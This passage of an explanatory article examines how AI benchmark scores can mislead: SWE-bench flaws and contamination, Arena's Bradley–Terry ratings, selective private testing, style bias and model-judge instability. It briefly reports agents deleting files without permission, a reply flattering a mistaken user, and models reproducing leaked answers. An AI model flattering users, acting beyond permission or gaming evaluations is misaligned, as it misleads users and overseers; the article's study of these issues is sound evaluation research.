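Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other can be misleading. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside the Standard-harness score of 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage made this comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over 7.8%. OpenAI had itself shown how much the harness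 could add to the older model's score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026).

### Faulty items and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from public software projects. A model is given a description of a problem and the existing code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, 27.6% of the benchmark. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

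OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the problems it audited, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. This rate does not apply to the 362 problems OpenAI did not audit, which are less likely to be faulty because models fail faulty problems more often. Still, a model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, close to the best score at the time, 80.9%.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test required a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so many correct fixes failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one problem in a piece of mathematical software covered three faults, but the description included only one of them.

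A model can still pass such tests if it has seen the official solution. Researchers call it contamination when test questions or answers are in a model's training data. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not state, and the model's written reasoning referred from memory to the software release that had introduced it.

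OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per problem. For certain tasks, all three reproduced official fixes or details of the problem descriptions, which is strong evidence that they had seen some of the benchmark. OpenAI also says that improvements on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to it during training. But it published examples without counting the leaked problems or estimating how many points they add, so the size of the effect is unclear.

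Expert review of every problem is expensive, but statistics can help find the items most likely to be flawed. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each item's properties together. On a sound item, stronger models are more likely to give the official answer. If they are less likely to give it, the official answer may be wrong. Land and Bikel applied the method to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Leaving aside items with no single right answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious ones had a wrong label. One of these items compared two replies about business etiquette, and the reply labelled as better claimed that women in Japan are expected to lead meetings.

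The 95% depends on another language model, GPT-5.4, which assessed whether each label was wrong using the judgements of several strong models. GPT-5.4 may share their mistakes, and strong models sometimes agree on a plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged items as a list for people to review. Simpler methods come close to the same result. For example, ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagree with the official answer gave 91.5% for the top 200.

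Wrong labels can also help to detect contamination. A model that has learned a benchmark's labels will repeat the wrong ones, much as GPT-5.2 passed tests that a model seeing them for the first time should have failed. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model built to score other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the suspected wrong labels on preference tests, compared with 38% for similar models. The gap is a reason to investigate, but Land and Bikel could not inspect the training data, and they note that tuning the model to these benchmarks could produce the same result.

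### Is the fixed test set to blame?

Rossiello and Subramaniam argue in *Static Benchmarks Are Broken* (2026) that scores are fragile because the questions are fixed while models train on much of the web. They say models learn the published questions and do worse when surface details change. They recommend newly generated questions, which no model could have seen. They accept that generated tests have weaknesses, but think these can be solved.

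The argument against static benchmarks is strongest for contamination, because correcting a benchmark cannot remove answers that a model has already trained on. The argument is weaker for wording. If models mainly remembered the exact text of questions, paraphrasing should hurt scores more than typos do, because it changes more of the text. In Brittlebench it hurt far less, although paraphrases that made questions easier could have hidden some of the effect. Lunardi and colleagues found that more models lost accuracy from paraphrasing on older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak, but the correlation (−0.33) covered only six benchmarks and was not statistically significant.

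A benchmark with new questions still needs a harness, so someone has to choose how to label and order the options and how to read a reply. Its answer key can also be wrong. Land and Bikel found that the most common source of incorrect answer labels was the mechanical rules that benchmark makers had used to produce them. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) proposed criteria for benchmarks that change over time and found that no existing approach fully met them.

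Evaluators can fix many of these faults and still use fixed questions. They can include several wordings of each item and report the range of scores and the exact harness used. They can also correct or drop bad items, and Land and Bikel's method for finding them needs only the stored marks of models that have already taken the test. Keeping the questions private limits leaks for as long as they stay secret.

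Scores from before and after a correction are not directly comparable unless someone marks the old answers again. Review can also miss many faults. SWE-bench Verified was itself a corrected version of an earlier benchmark. Three experts independently examined each of 1,699 problems from the original, and OpenAI kept 500. The 82 problems that the later audit found faulty had all passed that review.

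## How does pairwise comparison turn votes into a ranking?

Arena calculates its scores from visitors' votes, so it has no answer key that could contain mistakes. The scores are not percentages of correct answers.

### What happens to a vote

When a visitor enters a prompt, Arena shows replies from two anonymous models side by side, and the visitor can keep talking to both until one seems better. The visitor can then vote for the left reply, the right reply, a tie or "both are bad". Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote. In the data that Chiang and colleagues described in 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes were based on a single pair of replies.

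Arena discards some votes before it calculates scores. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, one filter limits the number of votes counted on the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. Another removes conversations in which visitors try to find out which models they are talking to (less than 4%). Since September 2025, Arena has also dropped votes from people whose voting looks arbitrary. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a new model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard.

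### The Bradley–Terry model

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model takes the opponents into account by giving each model a strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal strengths give each model a 50% chance. The further a rises above b, the closer A's chance gets to 100%.

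Arena finds the strengths by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting results that can go one of two ways. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a 2024 post from the research group that then ran Arena, sets out the calculation:

1. Each vote becomes a row of numbers, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model.
2. For any trial set of strengths, the formula gives the probability of the result the visitor chose. The penalty for that vote is minus the natural logarithm of this probability. A result with a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the total, and one with a probability of 10% adds 2.30.
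3. The software adjusts all the strengths together until the total penalty is as small as possible.

Voters compare some pairs of models much more often than others, so Arena gives each vote on those pairs less weight. This keeps the frequent pairs from dominating the result.

Arena's scores look like chess ratings because the site originally used Elo, the chess system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game. More surprising results cause larger adjustments, so the order of games matters. Suppose two models start at 1000 and play each other twice, winning once each, and a rating can change by at most 32 points per game. The model that won first ends on 998.5 and the other on 1001.5. Giving the later win more weight suits chess players, whose form changes, but most language models stay the same after release. Chiang and colleagues at first averaged the ratings over 1,000 random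 orders of the votes. In December 2023 they switched to Bradley–Terry, which uses all the votes at once, regardless of order.

### The 400-point scale

Arena kept the chess scale for its published scores. If A and B have scores R(A) and R(B), then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If model A beats model B in 64 of 100 votes, the odds are 64/36, or 1.78. The base-10 logarithm of 1.78 is 0.25, and multiplying that by 400 gives a gap of 100 points.

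If B also beats C in 64 of 100 votes, B leads C by another 100 points and A leads C by 200. The odds multiply, so A's odds against C are 1.78 × 1.78 = 3.16, which is a 76% chance of winning. The formula gives this prediction even if no visitor has compared A with C.

Arena's scores use base-10 logarithms, but its papers use natural logarithms, so the gap between two scores is easy to miscalculate. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) gives the formula with e and describes multiplying the strengths by 400 and adding 1000. Taken literally, this would turn 64 wins out of 100 into a gap of 230 points instead of 100. Arena's fitting function, reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), has a scale of 400, a base of 10 and a starting rating of 1000. It enters the two models as plus and minus the natural logarithm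 of 10 instead of +1 and −1, which converts the strengths to base 10 before the multiplication. The live leaderboard used the same settings in 2024, according to a reply to the user eduagarcia in *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*.

### Ties and margins of error

The basic formula allows only wins and losses, so Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Very different records can therefore produce the same score. A model that wins 64 votes and loses 36 leads by 100 points, and so does a model that wins 28, ties 72 and never loses. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes other versions of the method that give ties a probability of their own.

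A hundred votes leave a lot of uncertainty. In the example without ties, the 95% confidence interval for the 100-point gap runs from about 30 to 170 points. With 1,000 votes and the same share of wins, it would run from about 78 to 122 points.

Until July 2025, Arena estimated these intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing votes and recalculating the scores. It now uses a formula that gives almost the same intervals with much less computation. Since November 2025, Arena has also published each model's rank spread, the range from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow.

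In December 2025, LMArena, as the company was then called, published *Arena-Rank*, the software behind its leaderboards. A sample leaderboard in the documentation puts Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 1124 points (interval 1118 to 1131) and an earlier preview version second with 1098 (1082 to 1114). Since the intervals don't overlap, Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearly first, while the preview could be anywhere from second to sixth among the ten models shown. A 26-point lead on the base-10 scale means winning only about 54% of votes, but with enough votes, even such a slight preference gives a clear first place.

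The intervals also don't show whether the formula fits the data. Chiang and colleagues use intervals that remain valid when the formula is wrong, but in that case the intervals describe the uncertainty in the best-fitting strengths, which may still predict some match-ups badly.

### What the method assumes

Bradley–Terry gives each model one fixed strength, so 49 differences in strength describe all 1,225 possible pairs of fifty models. The assumption that strength is fixed mattered in the switch from Elo, because Chiang and colleagues had been combining votes for two versions of GPT-4. When they separated the versions, the one from March 2023 scored 1201 and the one from June scored 1152. Visitors may have preferred the older version, but the votes for the two versions also came at different times, from possibly different visitors and in comparisons with different opponents. The researchers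 brought the old version back to collect new votes, and it still did well.

The method also assumes that preferences are consistent. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and as often as B beats C. Fang and colleagues give rock–paper–scissors as a case where this fails. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 64% of an equal number of votes, the best fit gives all three models the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair instead of the actual 64%. Language models acting as judges can be inconsistent in this way too, as a later section describes.

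An overall score also depends on the mix of prompts, so it is useful only if that mix is relevant to the reader. Suppose model A wins 80% of votes against model B on programming and 40% on writing. If 60% of prompts are about programming and the rest are about writing, A wins 64% of all votes and leads by 100 points. If only 20% are about programming, A wins 48% and trails by 14 points, even though neither model has changed. An Arena score is therefore still an average over tasks, weighted by how often visitors submit prompts for each one.

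Arena's own changes can alter that mix. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats with one model that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These chats contain more programming and more long or difficult prompts. Arena found that visitors in these comparisons favoured the reply on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. It now estimates both effects in the regression so that they don't count towards a model's strength.

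LMSYS had already used the same technique to control for writing style, adding the differences in length and formatting between the two replies to the regression. Length had by far the largest effect. With these controls, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS cautions that the adjustment may also remove some real differences in quality, since a longer answer can be better because it explains more.

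### Better does not mean good enough

The formula uses only the difference between two models' strengths, so adding 200 points to every model's score would change none of its predictions. A score of 1124 therefore means nothing by itself, and it doesn't show how often the model's answers are correct, safe or useful.

On the earlier question about the Earth's atmosphere, one model might answer "oxygen" and the other "argon". Both are wrong, but a visitor may vote for the answer with the better explanation, which raises that model's score. If every model became worse in a way that left visitors' choices unchanged, the leaderboard would stay the same.

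The "both are bad" button records that neither answer was acceptable. But a method based on wins and losses can only treat the vote as a tie or ignore it, and neither option lowers both models' scores. Arena has since added measures that do not depend on preference alone. In July 2026 it launched a leaderboard that also accounts for factual accuracy, and in October it launched an index of failures by models working as agents, such as deleting files without permission.

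### Comparing the two methods on the same answers

A static benchmark and Arena use different questions, judges and ranking calculations, so comparing their rankings doesn't show which difference matters. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) varied only the calculation. They used stored outputs to rank existing systems both by aggregate ("global") scores and by Bradley–Terry. For Bradley–Terry, they decided each comparison by which output was closer to the correct answer, rather than by human vote.

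They used three datasets:

- Jigsaw, where nine systems judge whether online comments are toxic (63,812 comments).
- SST-5, where eight systems sort film reviews into five levels of sentiment (2,210 examples).
- CEval, where six systems rewrite a text to reverse its emotional tone (488 texts).

On Jigsaw, the pairwise ranking went badly wrong. Each system gives a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a comment is to be toxic. XGBoost, the least accurate system at 75%, always answered exactly 0 or 1. When it was right, it therefore beat a system that had answered 0.97, and it came first in the Bradley–Terry ranking. The most accurate systems, at nearly 90%, came well below it. A win by 0.03 counted as much as a loss by almost 1, so many tiny wins outweighed XGBoost's frequent large errors. (The dataset had no published answers for these comments, so the researchers used the majority verdict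 of the nine systems, and "accuracy" here partly means agreement with the others.)

Rounding every answer to 0 or 1 put XGBoost last, but 88% of the comparisons were then ties. Levtsov and Ustalov found that frequent ties make systems hard to tell apart, so a stable ranking takes many more comparisons. For example, if A wins 7 comparisons in 100, B wins 5 and 88 are ties, an evaluator needs more than 800 comparisons to get 100 with a winner. Counting each tie as half a win also lowers A's score from 58%, based on wins and losses alone, to 51%.

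Ties don't always distort the ranking this much. In a simulation based on CEval, the ranking still correlated at 0.8 with the original when half the results were ties. But if answers are simply right or wrong, pairwise comparison adds nothing to accuracy scores, because model A's wins minus its losses against model B equal the difference in their numbers of correct answers. If evaluators compare every pair on every item, Bradley–Terry must therefore give the same order as accuracy, and using only a sample of the comparisons adds noise.

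### Rare large errors

Levtsov and Ustalov also tested how the two methods treat a system that usually does well but occasionally fails badly. They copied the CEval outputs, added long random strings to a random 5% of the copied texts, and ranked the six originals and six spoiled copies together. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn an output into the reference text. The other aggregate score shown here, chrF, measures how many short character sequences the two texts share, with a maximum of 100.

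| System | Edit distance: original, spoiled | chrF: original, spoiled | Bradley–Terry: original, spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 1st, 3rd | 1st, 2nd | 1st, 2nd |
| MICE | 2nd, 8th | 3rd, 4th | 4th, 6th |
| Llama 2 | 4th, 9th | 5th, 6th | 3rd, 5th |
| LLaMA | 5th, 12th | 7th, 8th | 7th, 8th |
| GDBA | 6th, 11th | 11th, 12th | 9th, joint 11th |
| Crest | 7th, 10th | 9th, 10th | 10th, joint 11th |

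The spoiled copy of LLaMA ranked last under edit distance, even though 95% of its texts were identical to the fifth-place system's. It ranked just below the original under Bradley–Terry. Levtsov and Ustalov conclude that global scores can undervalue strong systems with rare but serious errors, and that pairwise comparison is better at identifying such systems.

The chrF results don't fit that conclusion, because chrF is also a global score and still kept every spoiled copy directly below its original. Robustness seems to depend on whether the score limits the effect of one bad answer. Edit distance has no upper limit, and the increase in Crowd's average implies about 2,200 extra edits for each spoiled text. With chrF, spoiling 5% of the texts can lower the average by at most 5 points. In a pairwise comparison, a disastrous answer loses once to each opponent, just as a slightly worse answer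 would.

The paper also scores how well each method ranks the originals above the spoiled copies, with 1 meaning that every original comes first. On this measure, edit distance was better than Bradley–Terry at separating the reliable systems from the ones that sometimes failed badly. Recalculating from the paper's own scores, with the smallest distances first, gives 0.87 for edit distance, compared with the 0.66 to 0.70 the paper reports for Bradley–Terry. The paper reports 0.37 for edit distance, but that figure matches a ranking that puts the largest distances, and so the worst systems, first.

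Giving these failures little weight is reasonable when the ranking is used to choose a model for help with drafting. The user can see that a reply is nonsense and ask again, so a model that writes better the rest of the time may be the right choice. It is a fault when the ranking is used to find fragility. Suppose visitors prefer A to B in 60% of votes, which is a lead of 70 points. If A then gives dangerous advice on a random 5% of prompts and loses all of those votes, it still wins 57% overall and leads by 49 points. A would drop the same 21 points if it lost those votes because its replies were harmless but a little less pleasant than B's.

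Accuracy has the same weakness, since it counts a dangerous mistake and a trivial one equally. Edit distance reflected the size of the errors, but the result depended on how much random text the researchers had added. The experiments also used only three datasets, mostly with older systems, and human voters might judge such failures differently. An evaluator looking for rare disasters would do better to define a serious failure in advance and count how often it happens, separately from the ranking. Arena's "both are bad" votes could contribute to such a count, though someone would still have to read the answers to tell the dangerous ones from the merely unhelpful.

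## How far can a ranking built from human votes be trusted?

Arena publishes confidence intervals because a different sample of votes would give somewhat different scores. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* that deleting two particular votes from a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to change the leader.

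The paper gives no collection dates, but the votes must date from 2024 or earlier because *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) used the same data. They cover 64 models and are a small part of the more than two million votes Arena had collected by October 2024.

### Finding the votes that matter most

Testing every possible pair of votes would mean fitting the Bradley–Terry model about 1.65 billion times, and larger groups would take far longer. Huang and colleagues use a shortcut:

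1. Fit the model to all the votes and pick two competitors with close scores, such as the first and the second.
2. For each vote, estimate how much deleting it would change the gap between them.
3. Delete the few votes that do most to keep the higher one ahead.
4. Fit the model again to the remaining votes and check whether the two have changed places.

In step 2, upsets matter most because a vote's pull on a score is proportional to the difference between the result and the probability the formula gave it. If a model had a 90% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down nine times as hard as a win would pull it up.

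Both of the deleted Chatbot Arena votes were upsets. One visitor asked how to package Python code, another wanted ideas for C++ projects, and each preferred a much weaker model's reply to that of GPT-4-0125-preview. Without those two losses, it changed places with GPT-4-1106-preview at the top. (The paper describes the swap in both directions, but deleting a model's losses can only help it, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have started second.)

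When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the replies, it rated the GPT-4 reply clearly better both times. Those ratings don't make the votes invalid, and if Arena deleted votes for being surprising, it would favour the models that already ranked highest.

The exact refit in step 4 confirms every reported reversal. The search can still miss smaller groups of votes that matter only in combination, so the numbers in the table are enough to change the leader but may not be the minimum.

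| Comparisons | Judged by | Number deleted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Match results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | Model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
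| MT-bench | Model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | Match results | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench has 80 carefully written questions, each with a follow-up, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and judges make its ranking more stable. But MT-bench also compares only six models, so each one appears in a much larger share of the votes. As a share of the average number of votes per model, the deletions needed to change the top-ranked model come to about 8% on MT-bench and 0.1% on Chatbot Arena. This reduces the difference from nearly 800-fold to about 74-fold, which is still large. The top two models on MT-bench may also have been further apart.

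### Was there a clear leader to begin with?

Huang and colleagues also ran 100 trials, each deleting a random 1% of the votes. The Chatbot Arena leader stayed first in 77 of the trials, and the leader in every other data set stayed first in all 100.

The 77% shows that the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, were practically tied. Deleting a random 1% of votes usually shifts the gap between two scores by about a tenth of its standard error, the typical size of the error due to sampling. For shifts that small to reverse the order in 23% of trials, the gap must have been only about 7% of a standard error. A statistically significant lead would need to be about two standard errors, so the data never supported a claim that either version was better.

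When the researchers removed all of the runner-up's comparisons from the data, changing the leader required deleting 38 comparisons instead of two. When they removed the models ranked second to fifth, it required deleting 63. These numbers are still small, but they are higher because the leader's closest remaining rival was further behind.

Close neighbours lower down were just as easy to swap. Deleting one vote reversed the 10th and 11th models, and deleting a different one reversed the 20th and 21st. The largest move reported for the human votes was between third and sixth place, which took 29 deletions. Exact ranks among close competitors are therefore fragile, but these results don't suggest that a few votes could lift a weak model to the top.

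Giving models with overlapping confidence intervals the same rank reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Under that rule, deleting 29 votes changed which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena. On WebDev Arena, where one model was alone in first place, it took 160 deletions to bring another model level with it, compared with 18 without the rule. Huang and colleagues see this as evidence that the ranking is still sensitive. But some sensitivity is unavoidable with any cut-off, because two intervals can overlap or miss each other by a fraction of a point. A new model joining a tie is also a much smaller change than a new winner.

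### Choosing which score to publish

Even a score based on many votes can mislead if the model tested differs from the one people can use. The version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Arena was an experimental one that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review and added the version that Meta had released for download.

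Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that Arena's rules gave a few large companies a wider advantage. They combined records of two million comparisons involving 243 models. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that companies could test several versions of a model on Arena under anonymous labels, see the scores privately and release only the version they preferred. It counted 27 versions that Meta tested this way between January and March 2025, all shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. It counted none from university laboratories.

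Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result, even if the versions of the model being tested are identical. If each score has a typical error of 10 points, the better of two identical versions will score about 6 points too high on average, the best of ten about 15 and the best of 27 about 20.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B in Arena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

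Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between their scores was statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can pick the higher score benefits from this noise. The gap between the two larger models is harder to attribute to chance, although one pair isn't enough to estimate how much companies usually gain.

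The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. In one passage, Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and in another, about 50 points from 20 versions. Arena objected that these numbers depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes came in.

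Arena's number is close to what luck alone would produce. If 50 equally good versions each had 3,000 votes, the luckiest would typically score about 14 points too high, and fresh votes would gradually correct this. But versions under development usually differ. If one really appeals more to Arena's visitors, its advantage will last no matter how many votes it receives. Arena considers this a benefit because private tests help companies find their best model. It benefits everyone else only if the version that Arena's visitors prefer is also better for other people and other tasks.

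Arena also said that it published a score only for the version a company released. Willison objected that companies could still test dozens of versions and release the one with the highest score.

Arena denied favouring large companies and said any company could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. It pointed to a policy on unreleased models it had published in March 2024. It also promised to state explicitly that companies could test several versions, which suggests the earlier policy had not made this clear.

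### Who receives the data?

Each time a model appears on Arena, the company running it can collect the visitor's prompt. Singh and colleagues estimated that 20.4% of all Arena data had gone to OpenAI and 19.2% to Google, compared with 29.7% to 83 open-weight models combined and 8.9% to another 41 models with fully open-source licences.

Arena disputed the paper's claim that open models received so little and put their share at 40.9%. But the shares of the paper's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, so most of the disagreement is about which models count as open.

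Some models also appeared much more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, whereas the highest share for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Arena said it showed the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors. It can adjust the scores by giving less weight to votes on frequent pairs, but companies whose models appear more often still collect more prompts.

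These prompts could help a company prepare for future votes. About 7% of the prompts Cohere received through Arena in December 2024 came up again word for word in January. To measure the possible benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model with different shares of Arena data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, where GPT-4o judged its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

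| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The 112% improvement claimed in the paper is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a static benchmark without human voters, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live site. The experiment does show that the data helps with similar prompts. Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had adapted narrowly to Arena, but the Arena data could have made it better at conversation in general, which MMLU doesn't measure.

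The paper also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's score is based on the prompts that were common when it was active, but the mix of prompts changes over time. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model before the mix changed altered the order of the others.

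### What has Arena changed?

Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as preliminary if voters tested the model anonymously before its release. The label stays until the model receives enough new votes. Arena had proposed the label only for companies that tested more than ten versions at once, and would have removed it after 2,000 new votes. The final rule covers every anonymously tested model but doesn't specify how many new votes are needed.

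Arena's current policy also addresses the Maverick problem. A company that launches a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the two are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues recommended.

Singh and colleagues mainly recommended that Arena publish every score, including those from private tests, but Arena has not adopted this. Companies may still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. Singh and colleagues also suggested a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time, but the only limits mentioned in Arena's policy are those of its system. Up to 80% of comparisons may include an unreleased model.

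Arena's policy on how often models appear has become less specific. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says that public models usually have an equal chance of appearing but that Arena may show new or leading ones more often. The current version still allows exceptions but no longer gives these examples.

Arena has a commercial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks. They supply the models, and Arena gives them conversation data from private tests to help them improve. Its changelog for September and October 2026 also refers to "our customers". None of this shows that Arena alters scores to please anyone. Outsiders can inspect Arena's software and run it on the released votes. But Arena releases only part of its data, so they can't fully check the published ranking or see how many weaker versions a company withdrew.

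### Careless and hostile votes

Arena's visitors have little reason to vote carefully. Zhao and colleagues (2024) replaced some votes in the public data with random ones and tracked the ranks of three models. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b fell from 36th to 41st and Llama-2-7b stayed 21st. With 5%, Llama-2-13b fell two places. Random votes therefore made these ranks less reliable without consistently helping or harming a particular model.

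Hostile votes had a larger effect because they all favour the same model. When the researchers assumed that 10% of the votes came from people trying to promote one model, the three models rose by four, nine and seven places. Nobody knew how many careless or hostile votes Arena received, and the simulation left out most of Arena's safeguards. The results show what could have happened to middle-ranking models in 2024. Arena has since added the filter for unusual voting patterns described earlier.

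Careless votes are hard to identify because careful people also disagree. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear instructions and unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. Their agreement ranged from −12 to 27 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement. A filter that removed everyone who disagreed with the majority would therefore remove many sincere votes.

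### What can style control correct?

Visitors may also vote for a reply because of how it looks, which LMSYS's style control, described earlier, tries to correct. With only length included, the formula becomes

log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + g × L

Here a and b are the models' strengths, L measures how much longer A's reply is than B's, and g is the advantage that length gives. To calculate L, LMSYS divides the difference in length by the combined length and standardizes the result. A 20-word difference therefore counts much more between replies of 20 and 40 words than between replies of 500 and 520. The full version adds similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

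LMSYS estimated the coefficient g at 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for each of the other three features. If g is measured per standard deviation, as is usual, a reply one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of votes between equally strong models. That advantage equals about 43 points on Arena's scale, more than many of the gaps between leading models.

However, length and formatting are correlated, so their effects are hard to separate. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the estimated effect of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because replies with lists also tend to be longer. Claude 3 Opus ranked 10th with both corrections, 14th with only the length correction, and 8th with only the formatting correction.

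LMSYS did not control which replies were long, so its regression can't separate a preference for length from a preference for the better explanations that longer replies may contain. A randomised trial comparing longer and shorter versions of the same answer would give better evidence. LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned to run such trials.

The effect of style can also vary by use. In August 2025, Arena found that style had a different effect for models that search the web, and returned that leaderboard to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores while it studied the question.

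Style control also corrects only for the features it measures, and LMSYS's four features don't include tone. Suppose two replies have the same length and layout, but one politely corrects a visitor's mistake and the other praises the visitor as if they were right. All four style differences are zero, so if the visitor votes for the praise, the whole vote counts towards that model's strength. The regression could include a measure of sentiment, but this would have the same problem as length, since a friendly reply may also be more helpful.

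## What happens when a language model does the comparing?

Human votes take time to collect, so many evaluators instead use a language model, called a model judge, to compare the answers. The judge receives the user's question, two answers and instructions for comparing them, and ends its reply with a verdict that the harness can read.

Arena-Hard, the fixed set of difficult Arena prompts, works this way. LMSYS (2024) extracted the original prompts automatically from 200,000 visitor prompts. The default instructions tell the judge to write its own answer first, look for mistakes in the other two, and consider how helpful, relevant and concise they are. The judge then chooses one of five verdicts: a tie, or a slight or significant advantage for either answer.

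### Why judge each pair twice?

Model judges often favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, a tendency called position bias. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare three models' answers to the same instructions in pairs. For over 96% of the instructions, at least one of the three preferences reversed when the two answers swapped places.

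Evaluators run each comparison in both orders and average the verdicts to offset the judge's position bias. If the judge always finds the first answer slightly better, the model under test gains a point when its answer comes first and loses one when it comes second, so the average is zero and the prompt counts as a tie. Averaging stops either model from benefiting from the bias, but it can't recover the verdict an unbiased judge would have given.

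To rank many models with fewer comparisons, evaluators have the judge compare each model's answers with stored answers from the same baseline model. A model that beats the baseline on 60% of prompts ranks above one that beats it on 55%, even though the judge never compares those two models directly.

### Asking the same judge again

In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (October 2026), Yorke tested how stable such verdicts are. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, judged a fixed set of answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts from GPT-4.1 mini and the baseline, o3-mini. Yorke set the judge's temperature, which controls how random its replies are, to zero.

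Each verdict counts from −2 (o3-mini significantly better) to +2 (GPT-4.1 mini significantly better), and the two orders are averaged. The aggregate score is then

score = 50 + 25 × (average verdict over all prompts)

Three identical runs gave scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. But on average, 21.2% of prompts had a different outcome from one run to another, where the outcome was a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a win for o3-mini or a tie. The score stayed steady because the changes mostly cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini.

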